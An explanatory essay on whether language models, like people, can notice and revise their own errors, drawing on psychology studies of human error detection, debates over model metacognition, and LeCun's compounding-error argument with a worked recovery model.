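# Do AI systems lack the human ability to notice and revise their own errors?

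## What does the claim say, and what would make the difference one of kind?

Self-correction means noticing an error in one's own work and replacing it with something better. Psychologists have studied it in people for decades, and since about 2023 computer scientists have studied it in language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which developers train to continue text. A common view holds that the two cases have little in common, because people notice and revisit their mistakes, while an AI system answers once and never reconsiders unless someone prompts it.

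Liangming Pan, who works on language models at the University of Arizona, described how people correct themselves in Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They reach a first solution, get feedback by reflecting or from some other source, and revise until the answer is right. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi wrote in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026) that a model "cannot form beliefs, revise them or check its output against the world". The comparison is uneven because the people Pan describes may draw on other sources, while the model in the everyday claim works alone.

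### The parts of self-correction

A pupil adds 47 and 38 and writes 75. The number looks too small, so the pupil rechecks the columns, finds a forgotten carry from the units, and writes 85. Parts of this process can fail separately, even though it feels like one act. Noticing that 75 is wrong is error detection, finding the missing carry is error localisation, and writing 85 is error correction. The trigger is whatever prompted the pupil to check, which here was the pupil's own sense that the number was low but could have been a doubtful look from a teacher. The correction also may not last, because the pupil may forget to carry again tomorrow.

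Research on people and research on language models divide error correction into much the same steps. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review of work on human error, separates detection, identification and recovery, and notes that a person can detect an error without identifying it, or identify it without recovering from it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines detection, localisation and correction separately for language models, and compares detection with correction on grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 labelled 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong, but repaired only 45 when Li asked it to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet repaired 43. It probably made the extra repairs by re-generation, which means solving the problem afresh and sometimes getting it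 right.

Both models are old, so the numbers can't be used to judge current systems. Li also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. The results still show that a single score for "self-correction" would reveal little.

Localisation can help even when something else detects the error. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write their reasoning as a series of complete, separate thoughts. After a check found the reasoning wrong, the model picked out the first faulty thought and the system resumed from the last good one. When an oracle (an outside source that knows the right answer) did the checking, they report that self-correction improved by 15–31%. That figure measures what a model can do once it knows that something is wrong.

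The everyday claim is mostly about what prompts the detection of an error. Blavier and colleagues list three ways people detect errors: through their own monitoring, through the environment, and through another person. Which one works depends on the error. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into the coffee machine has made a slip, an action that departs from the intention, and can detect it through their own monitoring. Someone with a wrong idea of how to make coffee has made a mistake in the plan. Because the action matches the intention, they have no mismatch to notice, and they usually correct the mistake only after a bad result or when someone else points it out.

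Researchers can test what triggers correction in models too. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers planted errors in a model's reasoning and let it continue with no hint of them. Models could detect the errors and recover within the same answer.

### Monitoring and control

Psychologists often describe the kind of checking the pupil does with a scheme from *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), which splits cognition into two levels. At the object-level, the pupil adds. At the meta-level, the pupil keeps a running model of how the adding is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level, as when the pupil notices that 75 looks low. Through control, the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object-level, as when the pupil adds the units again.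 Metacognition is monitoring one's own thinking and using what one finds to control it.

Monitoring and control can each occur without the other. Nelson and Narens call a mechanism that has monitoring but no control "spylike", and give the example of a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history. A pupil who senses that 75 is wrong but hands in the sheet because the bell has rung is in roughly that position. A pupil who re-adds every sum because the teacher insists on it, with no idea which ones are wrong, has control without monitoring. Claude 3 Haiku's undetected repairs look much like this second case.

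Monitoring also doesn't have to be accurate. In an experiment that Nelson and Narens recount, students were told to keep studying each item until they were sure they would get everything right on the test. They then recalled 49%. Their sense of what they had learned was badly off, but it still determined when they stopped studying. A language model with weak or distorted monitoring would therefore differ from these students in degree rather than in kind. Only a model with no monitoring, or with monitoring that never influenced anything, would fall outside the scheme. Since the scheme is defined only in terms of levels and flows of information, it leaves open whether a program could fit it.

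### How a language model answers

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context consists of the user's question and whatever the model has written so far. The model uses this context to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the context, and runs the computation again. If the model has written "75", it cannot delete it, but it can write more, and what it writes next will depend on a context that includes the 75.

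A plain chat model starts its answer immediately. Developers train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward), to first write a long chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that users may never see. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, these hidden tokens take up room in the context, but the system discards them between the steps of a conversation and carries over only the visible input and output. A correction made in the chain of thought therefore survives only as far as it shows in the answer. A conversation also doesn't by itself change the trained network, so the next user gets the same model.

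Together AI's developer guide *Reasoning* describes hybrid models whose chain of thought can be switched on or off, and OpenAI documents an effort setting that, depending on the model, can run from "none" to "max". So whether a model "answers once" may depend on its setting. A user who sees only the final answer does not see any working that came before it.

### The argument for a difference in kind

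The strongest current case for a difference in kind comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They compare human judgement with model output at seven stages, from perception to values, and find a "fault line" at every one. At the stage of metacognition their verdict is that models "lack metacognition entirely". They don't number their premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

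1. A language model produces text by sampling one token after another from a probability distribution that depends on the context. (Technical description.)
2. Nothing in this process separates true continuations from false ones, only likely from unlikely. (Partly empirical.)
3. More data and more parameters improve the probabilities and leave the process as it was. (Partly empirical.)
4. People have a further layer that monitors conflict, error and confidence, and that leads them to check, revise or withhold judgement. (Empirical.)
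5. Models have no such layer, and when one writes "I'm not sure", the words report no inner signal. (Empirical.)
6. Errors cost a model nothing, while a person's errors have consequences for relationships, livelihood and identity. (Mostly normative.)
7. So the gap is structural, and neither scale nor better scores will close it. (Conclusion.)

The technical description given by Quattrociocchi and colleagues is basically sound, but the picture they attach to it is more doubtful. They describe generation as a random walk on a graph, with tokens as the nodes and learned transition probabilities as the edges. In *Beyond Epistemia*, a direct reply, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object that the next token depends on an evolving context and on representations built up through many layers, which no fixed table of transitions between words can capture. The formula in the original paper does include the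 whole context, since it gives the distribution as P(· | c_t), where c_t is the entire sequence of tokens so far. A model that has written "75, wait, the carry" therefore has a different distribution over next tokens from one that has written only "75", and it can go on to write 85. So the formula allows for revision, even though the description of a random walk makes revision sound hopeless.

The claim that nothing separates true from false reads like a definition, yet it has empirical content. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that there is "no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". That is a statement about what happens inside the network, and researchers can look. (*Probing for Arithmetic Errors* is one such attempt: *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that simple probes of a model's internal activity reliably identify when it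 is likely to get a sum wrong.)

The argument about scale conflates how a model is built with what it learns. A larger model still predicts tokens by construction, but whether getting better at prediction ever brings monitoring with it depends on what large networks learn, which nobody can determine from the construction alone. Developers also change how models are trained. Communications of the ACM describes work at Google DeepMind that used reinforcement learning to train a model specifically to correct itself. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning from human feedback merely adjusts statistical tendencies. That is true, but it would also be true of any training that gave a network any ability.

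Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite neuroscience and studies of young children for the human side of the comparison. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a model doesn't know things in the human sense, but they think the comparison idealises people, who often express badly calibrated confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. They argue that much human reliability comes from written records, replication and adversarial review. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as part of a loop in which "the world, other agents, and institutions" push back, yet they compare it with a model that has none of these. Cabitza and Colombo's reply shows that a fair test has to give people and models the same help, though it doesn't show that models monitor anything.

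The argument depends mostly on the claim that models have no monitoring layer, which has little support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite two theoretical papers on why hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods, is inevitable. But a proof that a system will sometimes err doesn't show that it never notices an error, since people also inevitably err and still notice some of their errors. The Scientific American article describes an experiment in which 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models' reasons followed patterns of language, while people's reasons drew on facts and experience. The experiment didn't test whether either group noticed its own mistakes.

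*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, is a better guide. It finds that models' confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones only weakly to moderately, and concludes that models are not yet capable of robust metacognition. It also collects results in which models show some metacognition, and in which training or prompting improves it. Saying that AI systems "entirely" lack the ability looks too strong on that evidence, although the survey also reports a continuing debate about whether models monitor themselves or only simulate doing so.

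Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write, "Humans can refrain from judging; LLMs must predict." A model must produce a token, but its tokens can spell out "I don't know", which is also how people decline a question. The contrast holds only if those words mean nothing when a model writes them, which is the point in dispute.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that Epistemia, their name for the condition in which plausible wording takes the place of evaluation, persists "even when outputs are accurate, calibrated, or behaviorally aligned". A system is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. If a model managed this on new questions, with high confidence on some and low on others rather than quoting its average score every time, something in it would have to vary with its chance of being right. That is very close to the inner signal that, according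 to the argument, is missing. So either good calibration would count against the argument, or no behaviour could. If no behaviour could, the case no longer depends on a missing monitor and rests on something else, presumably stakes and accountability.

### Three readings of "in kind"

The argument above moves between three versions of the claim that models differ from people in kind, not just in degree. The first is that models lack a mechanism that people have. The second is that no training or added computation could give them the ability. The third is that they lack the normative standing that makes something count as correcting oneself. The first could be true and the second false, since a model that lacks the mechanism today might acquire it in next year's training. A model might also have the mechanism and still lack the standing.

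Experiments can test whether AI systems lack a mechanism for noticing and revising their errors. In Nelson and Narens's terms, a model would need an inner state that tracks its errors and affects what it writes next. A probe that reads an error signal out of a network establishes only that such a state exists. If the model never uses the signal, the researcher with the probe is doing the monitoring. Tests that plant errors without prompting the model to look for them can help show whether the state affects what it writes. Evidence about people also matters, because the contrast shrinks if they too depend heavily on outside triggers.

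Showing that AI systems can never acquire the ability to notice and revise their own errors would require an argument from how they work, such as a proof that a system that can only append tokens must fail to recover from its errors. No number of failures by existing models would be enough. Communications of the ACM reports that Ryo Kamoi of Penn State University and his colleagues identified detection as the bottleneck in self-correction, but their finding was about the models of the time. A single trained model that reliably caught and repaired its own errors would refute the claim that the ability is unreachable. Both sides would first have to agree on what counts as supplying the ability, since Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard search tools and external memory as partial mitigations that leave the underlying system unchanged.

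Experiments can't settle whether a model has the standing to correct itself. On this reading, correcting oneself requires having been committed to the first answer and being answerable for it. A thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees, but few people would say that it had admitted a mistake. Similarly, a model could match people on every test of detection and repair and still not be correcting itself. Deciding whether it is would take philosophical argument about what commitment is and whether it needs stakes of the kind that Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe. People do correct themselves when almost nothing is at stake, for example when they rub out a wrong answer in a crossword they are doing alone.

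## How well do people notice and revise their own errors?

Psychologists have studied many kinds of human self-correction, from people fixing a wrong keypress within a second to researchers coming to doubt their own published findings years later. People are good at correcting quick slips such as wrong keypresses, but much worse at finding flaws in their own reasoning. Reasoning matters more for the comparison with language models, because people usually want a model to answer a question.

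### Errors caught within a second

In the 1960s the British psychologist Patrick Rabbitt had people press one of several keys, as fast as they could, depending on which symbol appeared. Although nobody told them when they had made a mistake, they corrected most of their errors by pressing the right key straight afterwards, and these corrections were faster than their ordinary correct responses. Looking at the symbol again and deciding afresh would have taken at least the usual time, so they can't have made the corrections that way. They had probably already started choosing the right key when they pressed the wrong one.

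Rabbitt also found that people respond more slowly just after an error. Part of this slowing seems to be a reaction to surprise. Wim Notebaert and colleagues reported in 2009 that when a task is so hard that errors are common, people slow down after their rare correct responses instead. This makes the slowing weaker evidence that people have registered the error and are taking more care, which would be control in Nelson and Narens's sense.

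The brain can begin to detect an error before anyone could have told the person about it. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a dip in voltage called the error-related negativity, which, according to *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, peaks 50 to 100 milliseconds after a wrong response and seems to come from the posterior medial frontal cortex. Researchers still disagree about what produces the dip. Some think it reflects a conflict between the response just made and the correct one, and that this conflict keeps building after the person responds. Others think it is a prediction error, a response to an outcome that is worse than expected.

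The dip doesn't always go with awareness. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* recounts that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found it equally after errors that participants reported and errors that they missed. For about a decade, researchers generally accepted that the brain registers errors that the person doesn't notice. But *Error awareness and the insula* describes several later experiments in which people were less likely to notice an error when the dip was smaller, although a number of other studies have found no such relationship. In *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*, Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out that all of this work relies on participants to signal the errors they notice. Someone who half suspected an error but didn't signal it counts as unaware. Some of the dip after "unnoticed" errors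 may therefore come from errors that people dimly noticed.

People can also be aware of an error when the dip is missing. *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which distracting symbols surround the one people have to respond to. On some trials a mask made that target invisible, so participants could tell they had pressed a wrong key without knowing which key was right. These errors produced no early dip, but they did produce a later brain response, the error positivity, which researchers link more closely to awareness. So people seem to have at least two ways of registering an error.

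People even correct errors they don't notice. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* reports an experiment in which 14 participants had to look away from a spot that appeared to one side. They looked the wrong way on 27.5% of trials and noticed about half of these errors. They looked straight back to the correct side after 93.1% of the errors they missed, but after only 63.5% of the errors they noticed. Perhaps errors are harder to notice when people correct them quickly. Either way, people's corrections are a poor guide to which errors they noticed. Li's tests of Claude 3 Haiku showed a similar mismatch, though probably for a different reason.

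### Speech and conversation

Keypresses and eye movements are simple acts with one right response. Speech is closer to what a language model does, because a speaker can't delete a word after saying it and, like the model, can only add more words.

The classic study of how people correct their own speech is Levelt's *Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (1983). He asked 53 Dutch-speaking adults to describe patterns of coloured dots joined by lines, clearly enough for a listener to draw each pattern from the tape. They made 959 repairs in 2,809 descriptions, or about one for every three descriptions. A typical repair, in translation, is "from white dot right, uh, left to blue dot". The number of repairs per speaker ranged from 1 to 49.

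Only 42% of the repairs corrected an error. In another 30%, the speaker replaced something correct with something clearer or more precise, such as changing "a blue spot" to "a blue disc". Most of the rest were hesitations or repetitions that changed nothing. People therefore revise their speech without being asked, and often for reasons other than error.

To find out how many errors the speakers missed, Levelt compared every colour name in their descriptions with the pattern. Speakers had named a wrong colour 472 times and corrected 218 of these errors, or 46%. They corrected about 15% of wrong colour names in the middle of a phrase and 57% of those at the end of one. Levelt concluded that people attend more closely to their own speech toward the end of a phrase.

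The 46% correction rate probably understates how well speakers monitor themselves. Some may have noticed a wrong colour and not bothered to correct it. Others may have mistaken orange for red when they looked, and so had no mismatch to notice. Speakers may also catch some errors before saying the word, which would explain a hesitation followed by the right colour, but nobody can count those. Even so, 254 errors went uncorrected, and a listener drawing the dots from the tape would have got those wrong.

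Levelt thought that speakers catch their errors by listening to what they say, aloud or in inner speech, and comparing it with what they meant. On his account, they have little or no access to the process that produces their sentences, so they check their speech with the same comprehension system they use for other people. He preferred this account partly because it needs no second system for checking, but admitted that the evidence could not yet decide between it and the alternative, in which speakers monitor the production process directly. If Levelt is right, much of human self-monitoring consists of interpreting one's own output. A language model also takes in its own output, but it is harder to say whether it has anything like a speaker's intention to compare that output with.

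Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied recordings of everyday talk and found self-correction "vastly more common" than correction by others. They give no counts, but they explain the difference. A speaker has the first chance to fix a problem, within the same turn, and a second chance just after it. Listeners usually wait until the turn is over, and often a little longer, which gives the speaker extra time. When listeners do step in, they tend to say "Huh?" or "Who?", or repeat the doubtful word, and leave the fix to the speaker.

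One of Schegloff and colleagues' examples comes from a game of water tag. A boy called Steven counts to ten but says "eleven" instead of "seven". A girl repeats the end of his count in a questioning tone, and he gives the same wrong sequence again. Only when a second girl asks, "Eleven?" does he say, "Seven, eight, nine, ten." This is self-correction by the researchers' definition, because Steven supplied the right number himself, but the girls noticed the error and located it. People's reputation for correcting themselves may rest partly on a convention of letting speakers fix errors that others have pointed out.

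Moerman (1977), in *The preference for self-correction in a Tai conversational corpus*, found a similar preference in Thai, so it isn't unique to English. Some errors still go uncorrected. In one of the American recordings, an Avon saleswoman talks about a perfume "which is the newest fragrances", and neither she nor the customer corrects it.

### Typing, and who made the error

People have many more errors to correct when they type than when they speak. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) puts the error rate at about 10–15% in typing, compared with under 1% in speech. Correcting a typing error also takes more steps, because the typist has to stop, delete the wrong letter, type the right one and resume the word at the correct point.

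Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump studied typing in 2010 to separate the errors people register from the errors they report. Skilled typists typed words that appeared on a screen, while the computer sometimes inserted errors into correctly typed words and silently corrected some of the typists' real errors. When asked about their errors, the typists relied on the screen, taking the blame for errors the computer had inserted and credit for words it had fixed. But their typing slowed down after their own errors, even when the computer had corrected them, and did not slow down after inserted ones.

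Logan and Crump concluded that typists have two error-detection processes, one based on their keystrokes and one based on how the text looks. The typists' reports were wrong even though their fingers had responded to the real errors. Asking people whether they made an error can therefore give a different answer from watching what they do next, and the same could easily be true of a language model.

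### Reasoning

The errors discussed so far are mostly slips, but people also make errors of reasoning, and many don't catch them. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents. If it cost 10, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. Most adults could check this in a few seconds, but many never do.

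The traditional explanation is that people's quick intuition is wrong, and that those who answer correctly have stopped to think and overruled it. If so, reflection would be a very effective form of self-correction, at least for people who do it. Researchers test this explanation with the two-response method, in which people answer the same problem twice. In one version, described in *Adieu Bias* (2024), participants first memorise a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid, which takes up the mental resources they would need for careful thought. They then have three seconds to answer the problem. After recalling the dots, they see the problem again and answer without time pressure.

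Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used this method in a series of studies and found that most people who were right in the end had been right the first time. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that this is true of the vast majority of correct second answers across research of this type. Time pressure and the memory task reduce the number of correct answers only slightly. The people who get these problems right mostly have good intuitions, and those who start with a wrong answer seldom correct it by reflecting.

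Three seconds and a few dots make careful thought harder, but they may not prevent it entirely. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* also reports a dispute about what the wrong answers mean. Some critics think that people who fail have misunderstood the problem from the start, so more thought would not help them. That would change the explanation for their errors, but they would still have failed to notice that something was wrong, even with all the time they wanted.

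*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would notice their errors if they looked at their own answers as critically as they look at other people's. The researchers gave 237 people online five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and had them choose an answer and write an argument for it. Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer next to an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two, presenting the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's and a different answer as the participant's own.

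Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed that one of their own arguments had been presented as a stranger's, though only a third of them could identify the problem where this happened. Among the rest, who presumably believed the argument was a stranger's, 56% rejected it. They were fairly good at judging which arguments to reject, turning down 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers compared with 41% of those for correct answers. The share with the correct answer rose from 41% to 62%.

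A second experiment, with 174 people, measured how critical participants had been of their answers in the first place. They gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. On the problem that the researchers later swapped, 17% of those who had been wrong changed their answer, as did 13% of those who had been right. The paper's discussion gives 5% instead of 17%, apparently because only about 5% moved to the correct answer while the others exchanged one wrong answer for another. That would fit the fall in the overall share of correct answers from 63% to 57%. Having to justify their answers did not help these people find their errors. After the swap, those who missed it rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for correct ones.

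The experiments only partly support the idea that people can see the flaws in their arguments perfectly well but don't look. The swap disguised who had written the argument, but it also gave people a different answer to regard as their own, and for those who had been wrong, this new answer was correct. Some of them may just have stuck with whatever answer they took to be theirs. But stubbornness alone would have led them to reject good and bad arguments equally often, and they didn't. Those who missed the swap had also done worse on the problem than those who noticed it, so the figures may not hold for more careful reasoners. Even when people thought they were judging a stranger's argument, they rejected about four in ten of their own correct answers.

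Trouche and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to disagreement. People examine an argument closely when they reject its conclusion and superficially when they accept it, and they nearly always accept the conclusion of an argument they have just produced. The researchers suggest that this may even be sensible in conversation, where a speaker can open with a weak argument and wait for someone to object. When people reason alone, the same habit leaves their errors uncorrected.

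### Going back to an answer

People taking an exam have a good reason to reconsider their answers, and often the time, but they are also wrongly advised to stick with their first answer. *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy* (2005), by Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller, addresses this widespread belief about multiple-choice tests. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues later described checking it against the midterm exams of 1,561 psychology students at the University of Illinois, looking for signs of changed answers. Of the 3,291 changes they found, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong and 23% from one wrong answer to another. They also reviewed 33 studies and found none in which students lost marks by changing answers.

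When students revise their answers, they improve them about twice as often as they spoil them. That is a much better record than people had in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment, probably because students choose which answers to change. In a later study that a psychology teacher describes in The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam*, students marked each answer as "known" or a "guess" while they worked. Their first answers were wrong more than half the time on the questions they were least sure of, so their doubt was a good guide to which answers most needed another look.

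The Illinois figures can't show how many errors students missed, because nobody reports how many wrong answers they left unchanged. Levelt did count uncorrected colour names. The students made only about two changes each, and they may well have doubted many more answers that they decided to leave.

Wirtz and colleagues think regret explains people's reluctance to change their answers. Changing a right answer to a wrong one feels more foolish than failing to change a wrong one, so people remember it better. They tested this by giving students difficult questions from college and graduate admissions tests and letting them mark two answers when they were unsure. Sticking with the first instinct led to more wrong answers than switching, but the students remembered the opposite. They may have been good at noticing likely errors during the test, but learned to ignore their doubts because they misremembered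 how past revisions had turned out.

Scientists have years to reconsider their answers, and a professional duty to do so. The Loss-of-Confidence Project asked psychologists to name a published finding of their own that they no longer believed because of a mistake they had made. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) reports that the project drew 13 statements. Simine Vazire admitted that she had run many more analyses than her paper reported and picked the most striking results. Julia Strand had published evidence that a pulsing circle on a screen makes speech easier to follow. While trying to repeat the experiment, she discovered that a timer had artificially slowed responses in the condition without the circle.

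Strand found the error through her own further work, but others needed help. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine asked a journal to retract a paper after a colleague, who wanted to use their data in a workshop, questioned the analysis. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann gave up a finding about Germans with noble-sounding surnames after another researcher reanalysed an expanded version of their data. Several more saw their mistakes after learning better statistics. In most of these cases the authors needed new information or new standards to see the problem, and rereading the paper with only the knowledge they had when they wrote it might not have helped.

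Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously and found that 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. More than half of that group blamed a mistake or poor judgement by the researchers. Only 17% of the cases were on the public record. The most common reason for not going public, given by 68%, was that they didn't feel sure enough, which is reasonable because a doubt isn't yet a detected error. But 46% said the finding hadn't attracted much attention, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and 24% worried about how others would see it.

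The survey recruited people through mailing lists and social media, and scientists with doubts to report may have been more likely to answer, so the 44% may be too high for scientists in general. This bias less easily explains the gap between private doubt and public correction, because the gap appears among the people who admitted to doubts. In Nelson and Narens's terms, many of these scientists have monitoring without control.

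### What people do without a prompt

How well people notice their own errors depends mostly on whether they have something to compare their answer with, as they do when they say "red" but mean "blue". Detecting such errors takes little effort, and people do it constantly, sometimes without knowing it. They correct their speech without being prompted, though they also miss many errors.

A person who thinks that the ball costs 10 cents has no such standard, and would have to find the error using the same understanding that produced it. People can catch the error by checking the sum, and unease about the answer sometimes leads them to do so, as it does in exams. But they often don't check without a prompt. They do better when they have a reason to disagree, even if the argument they disagree with is their own, presented as someone else's.

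The everyday claim that people notice and revise their own errors is therefore accurate when they misspeak or mistype, but overstates their ability when they reason. A model that answers a logic problem wrongly and moves on is doing what most people in Trouche and colleagues' second experiment did when their first answer was wrong. Only a study that gives people and models the same answers to revise can show which do this more often. These experiments may also underestimate people, because they mostly used short problems that participants had no reason to think about again. Someone who cares about a question may come back to it a week later and see what was wrong. Strand, for example, found the timer error when she went back to her own experiment to build on it.

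## Can a system that writes one token at a time recover from an error?

A language model, like a speaker, can correct an error only by adding more words. Some researchers doubt that this can work, because every wrong token stays in the context. One error might lead to another, and the model might move further from a correct answer the longer it writes.

### The compounding-error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, pictured the possible answers to a question as a branching tree in which only some branches hold correct answers. Each new token has some probability e of taking the model off those branches. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

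P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens stays right about 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time, or once in 23,000 attempts. A better model only delays this decline. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when e is 0.1%. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

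The algebra is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. Miranda lists three: every token is equally likely to go wrong, errors are independent of one another, and an answer that has gone wrong stays wrong. LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). But the third assumption matters most here, because it rules out self-correction from the start.

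More recent theory sometimes makes the same assumption. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) defines the distance between an output and a correct one so that adding text can never reduce it. By that definition, a model that writes "75, no, 85" is no nearer to the right sum than one that stops at 75, though most people marking the sum would say it was nearer.

### Adding recovery

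Suppose instead that an answer that has gone off track returns with probability r at each token. If p_n is the chance of being on track after n tokens, then

p_(n+1) = (1 − e) × p_n + r × (1 − p_n)

The term with e covers answers that were on track and stayed there, and the term with r covers answers that were off track and came back. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so e × p = r × (1 − p), which gives p = r/(r + e). With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the answer is on track about 95% of the time. The probability gets close to that level within about 20 tokens and stays there, even in answers of 1,000 or 10,000 tokens. Setting r to zero gives LeCun's formula again.

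An r of 0.2 is generous, since it means that a derailed answer recovers after five tokens on average, which is only a few words. But the long-run share of answers on track depends only on the ratio of r to e. If errors came once in 1,000 tokens and took 50 tokens to repair, the share would still be about 95%. Even a very weak tendency to recover makes a large difference. With e at 1% and r at only 0.1%, about 9% of answers would be on track at 1,000 tokens, about 2,000 times LeCun's figure.

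LeCun's formula gives the chance that an answer never goes wrong, while the one with recovery gives the chance that it is right at a particular moment, such as the end. A model with e = 0.01 and r = 0.2 would still go wrong nine or ten times in 1,000 tokens. These errors would be a serious problem in a contract, where every clause has to be right, but a much smaller one in the steps of a calculation.

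*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun's slides cite, had already included recovery in its mathematics. It proves that when a task repeats the same operation many times, long-run accuracy can't exceed c/(c + ε), where ε is the error rate per step and c is the chance of recovering. This has the same form as r/(r + e). The paper's conclusion is pessimistic because it assumes that c is far smaller than ε. Its c covers only lucky recoveries, as when a wrong intermediate number happens to lead to the right next one. A model that noticed the wrong number and recalculated it would have a much higher c, but the proof doesn't show whether a model can do that.

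LeCun's e is also ambiguous. It could mean the chance of writing something false, and 1% may be realistic for some models and tasks, but a false statement needn't ruin the answer. It could instead mean the chance of writing a token after which no continuation leads to a correct answer. Such an error is permanent by definition, but it should be much rarer, because an answer that starts with "75" can still continue with "no, 85". The argument works only if ordinary mistakes are permanent, which is an empirical question.

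### What the simple model leaves out

Some tokens are much easier to get right than others. Models rarely make a mistake in writing "the total is", but they might well get the next number wrong. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) gather measurements suggesting that only about 5–10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and propose that these have a higher error rate than the rest. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each had a 1% chance of error and the others were always correct, the whole answer would be right about 40% of the time even if the model never recovered from an error.

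If the number of critical tokens grows in proportion to the length of the answer, this only slows the decline. Arbuzov and colleagues think the number grows more slowly, or even levels off, but they acknowledge that they haven't fitted their model to data.

Errors also depend on one another, which can help or hurt. If they come in clusters, they spoil fewer answers than the same number spread evenly. But Arbuzov and colleagues also describe how the tokens after a wrong choice at an important point tend to fit that choice, so the model continues its mistake fluently. Recovery may therefore be least likely for the errors that matter most. A single r can't represent this, because it gives a misspelling the same chance of repair as a false premise. It also gives a new error the same chance as one made 1,000 tokens earlier, on which a whole argument may now rest.

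### Correcting text without deleting it

A model can supersede an early error with later text, although the wrong tokens stay where they are. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that such an error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself", which is true in the sense that those tokens remain. When one of Levelt's speakers said "right, uh, left", a listener could replace "right" with "left". Someone reading a model's answer can treat a correction the same way, and in effect the model can too.

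After a model corrects a wrong number, both numbers stay in its context, and it may use either when it computes later tokens. The correction therefore has to keep the model using the right number for the rest of the answer. A person listening to a speaker probably soon forgets the exact words that the speaker took back.

Models can also keep their errors out of the final product. A reasoning model can write 75 in its chain of thought, correct it there, and give only 85 in the answer, much as a speaker may catch a wrong word in inner speech. A model with software tools can edit a mistake out of a file, though the mistake remains in the model's context.

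### What one pass can compute

LeCun also objects that a language model performs a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. In his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he added that a model spends the same amount of computation on each token however hard the question is, whereas people spend more time on harder problems.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks of stacked layers. To produce a token, the model passes information through each layer once. It can do many computations in parallel within a layer, but a network with 50 layers can perform only about 50 stages of work in sequence. A longer question increases the work at each stage, but the number of stages stays the same.

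This matters for tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a similar task. Without intermediate steps, the models were generally right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing among five positions. When the models wrote down the arrangement after each instruction, they learned to solve the task.

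Writing out intermediate steps helps because each token is fed back into the model's first layer. The next pass can start from the result the model has just written instead of working it out again. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can.

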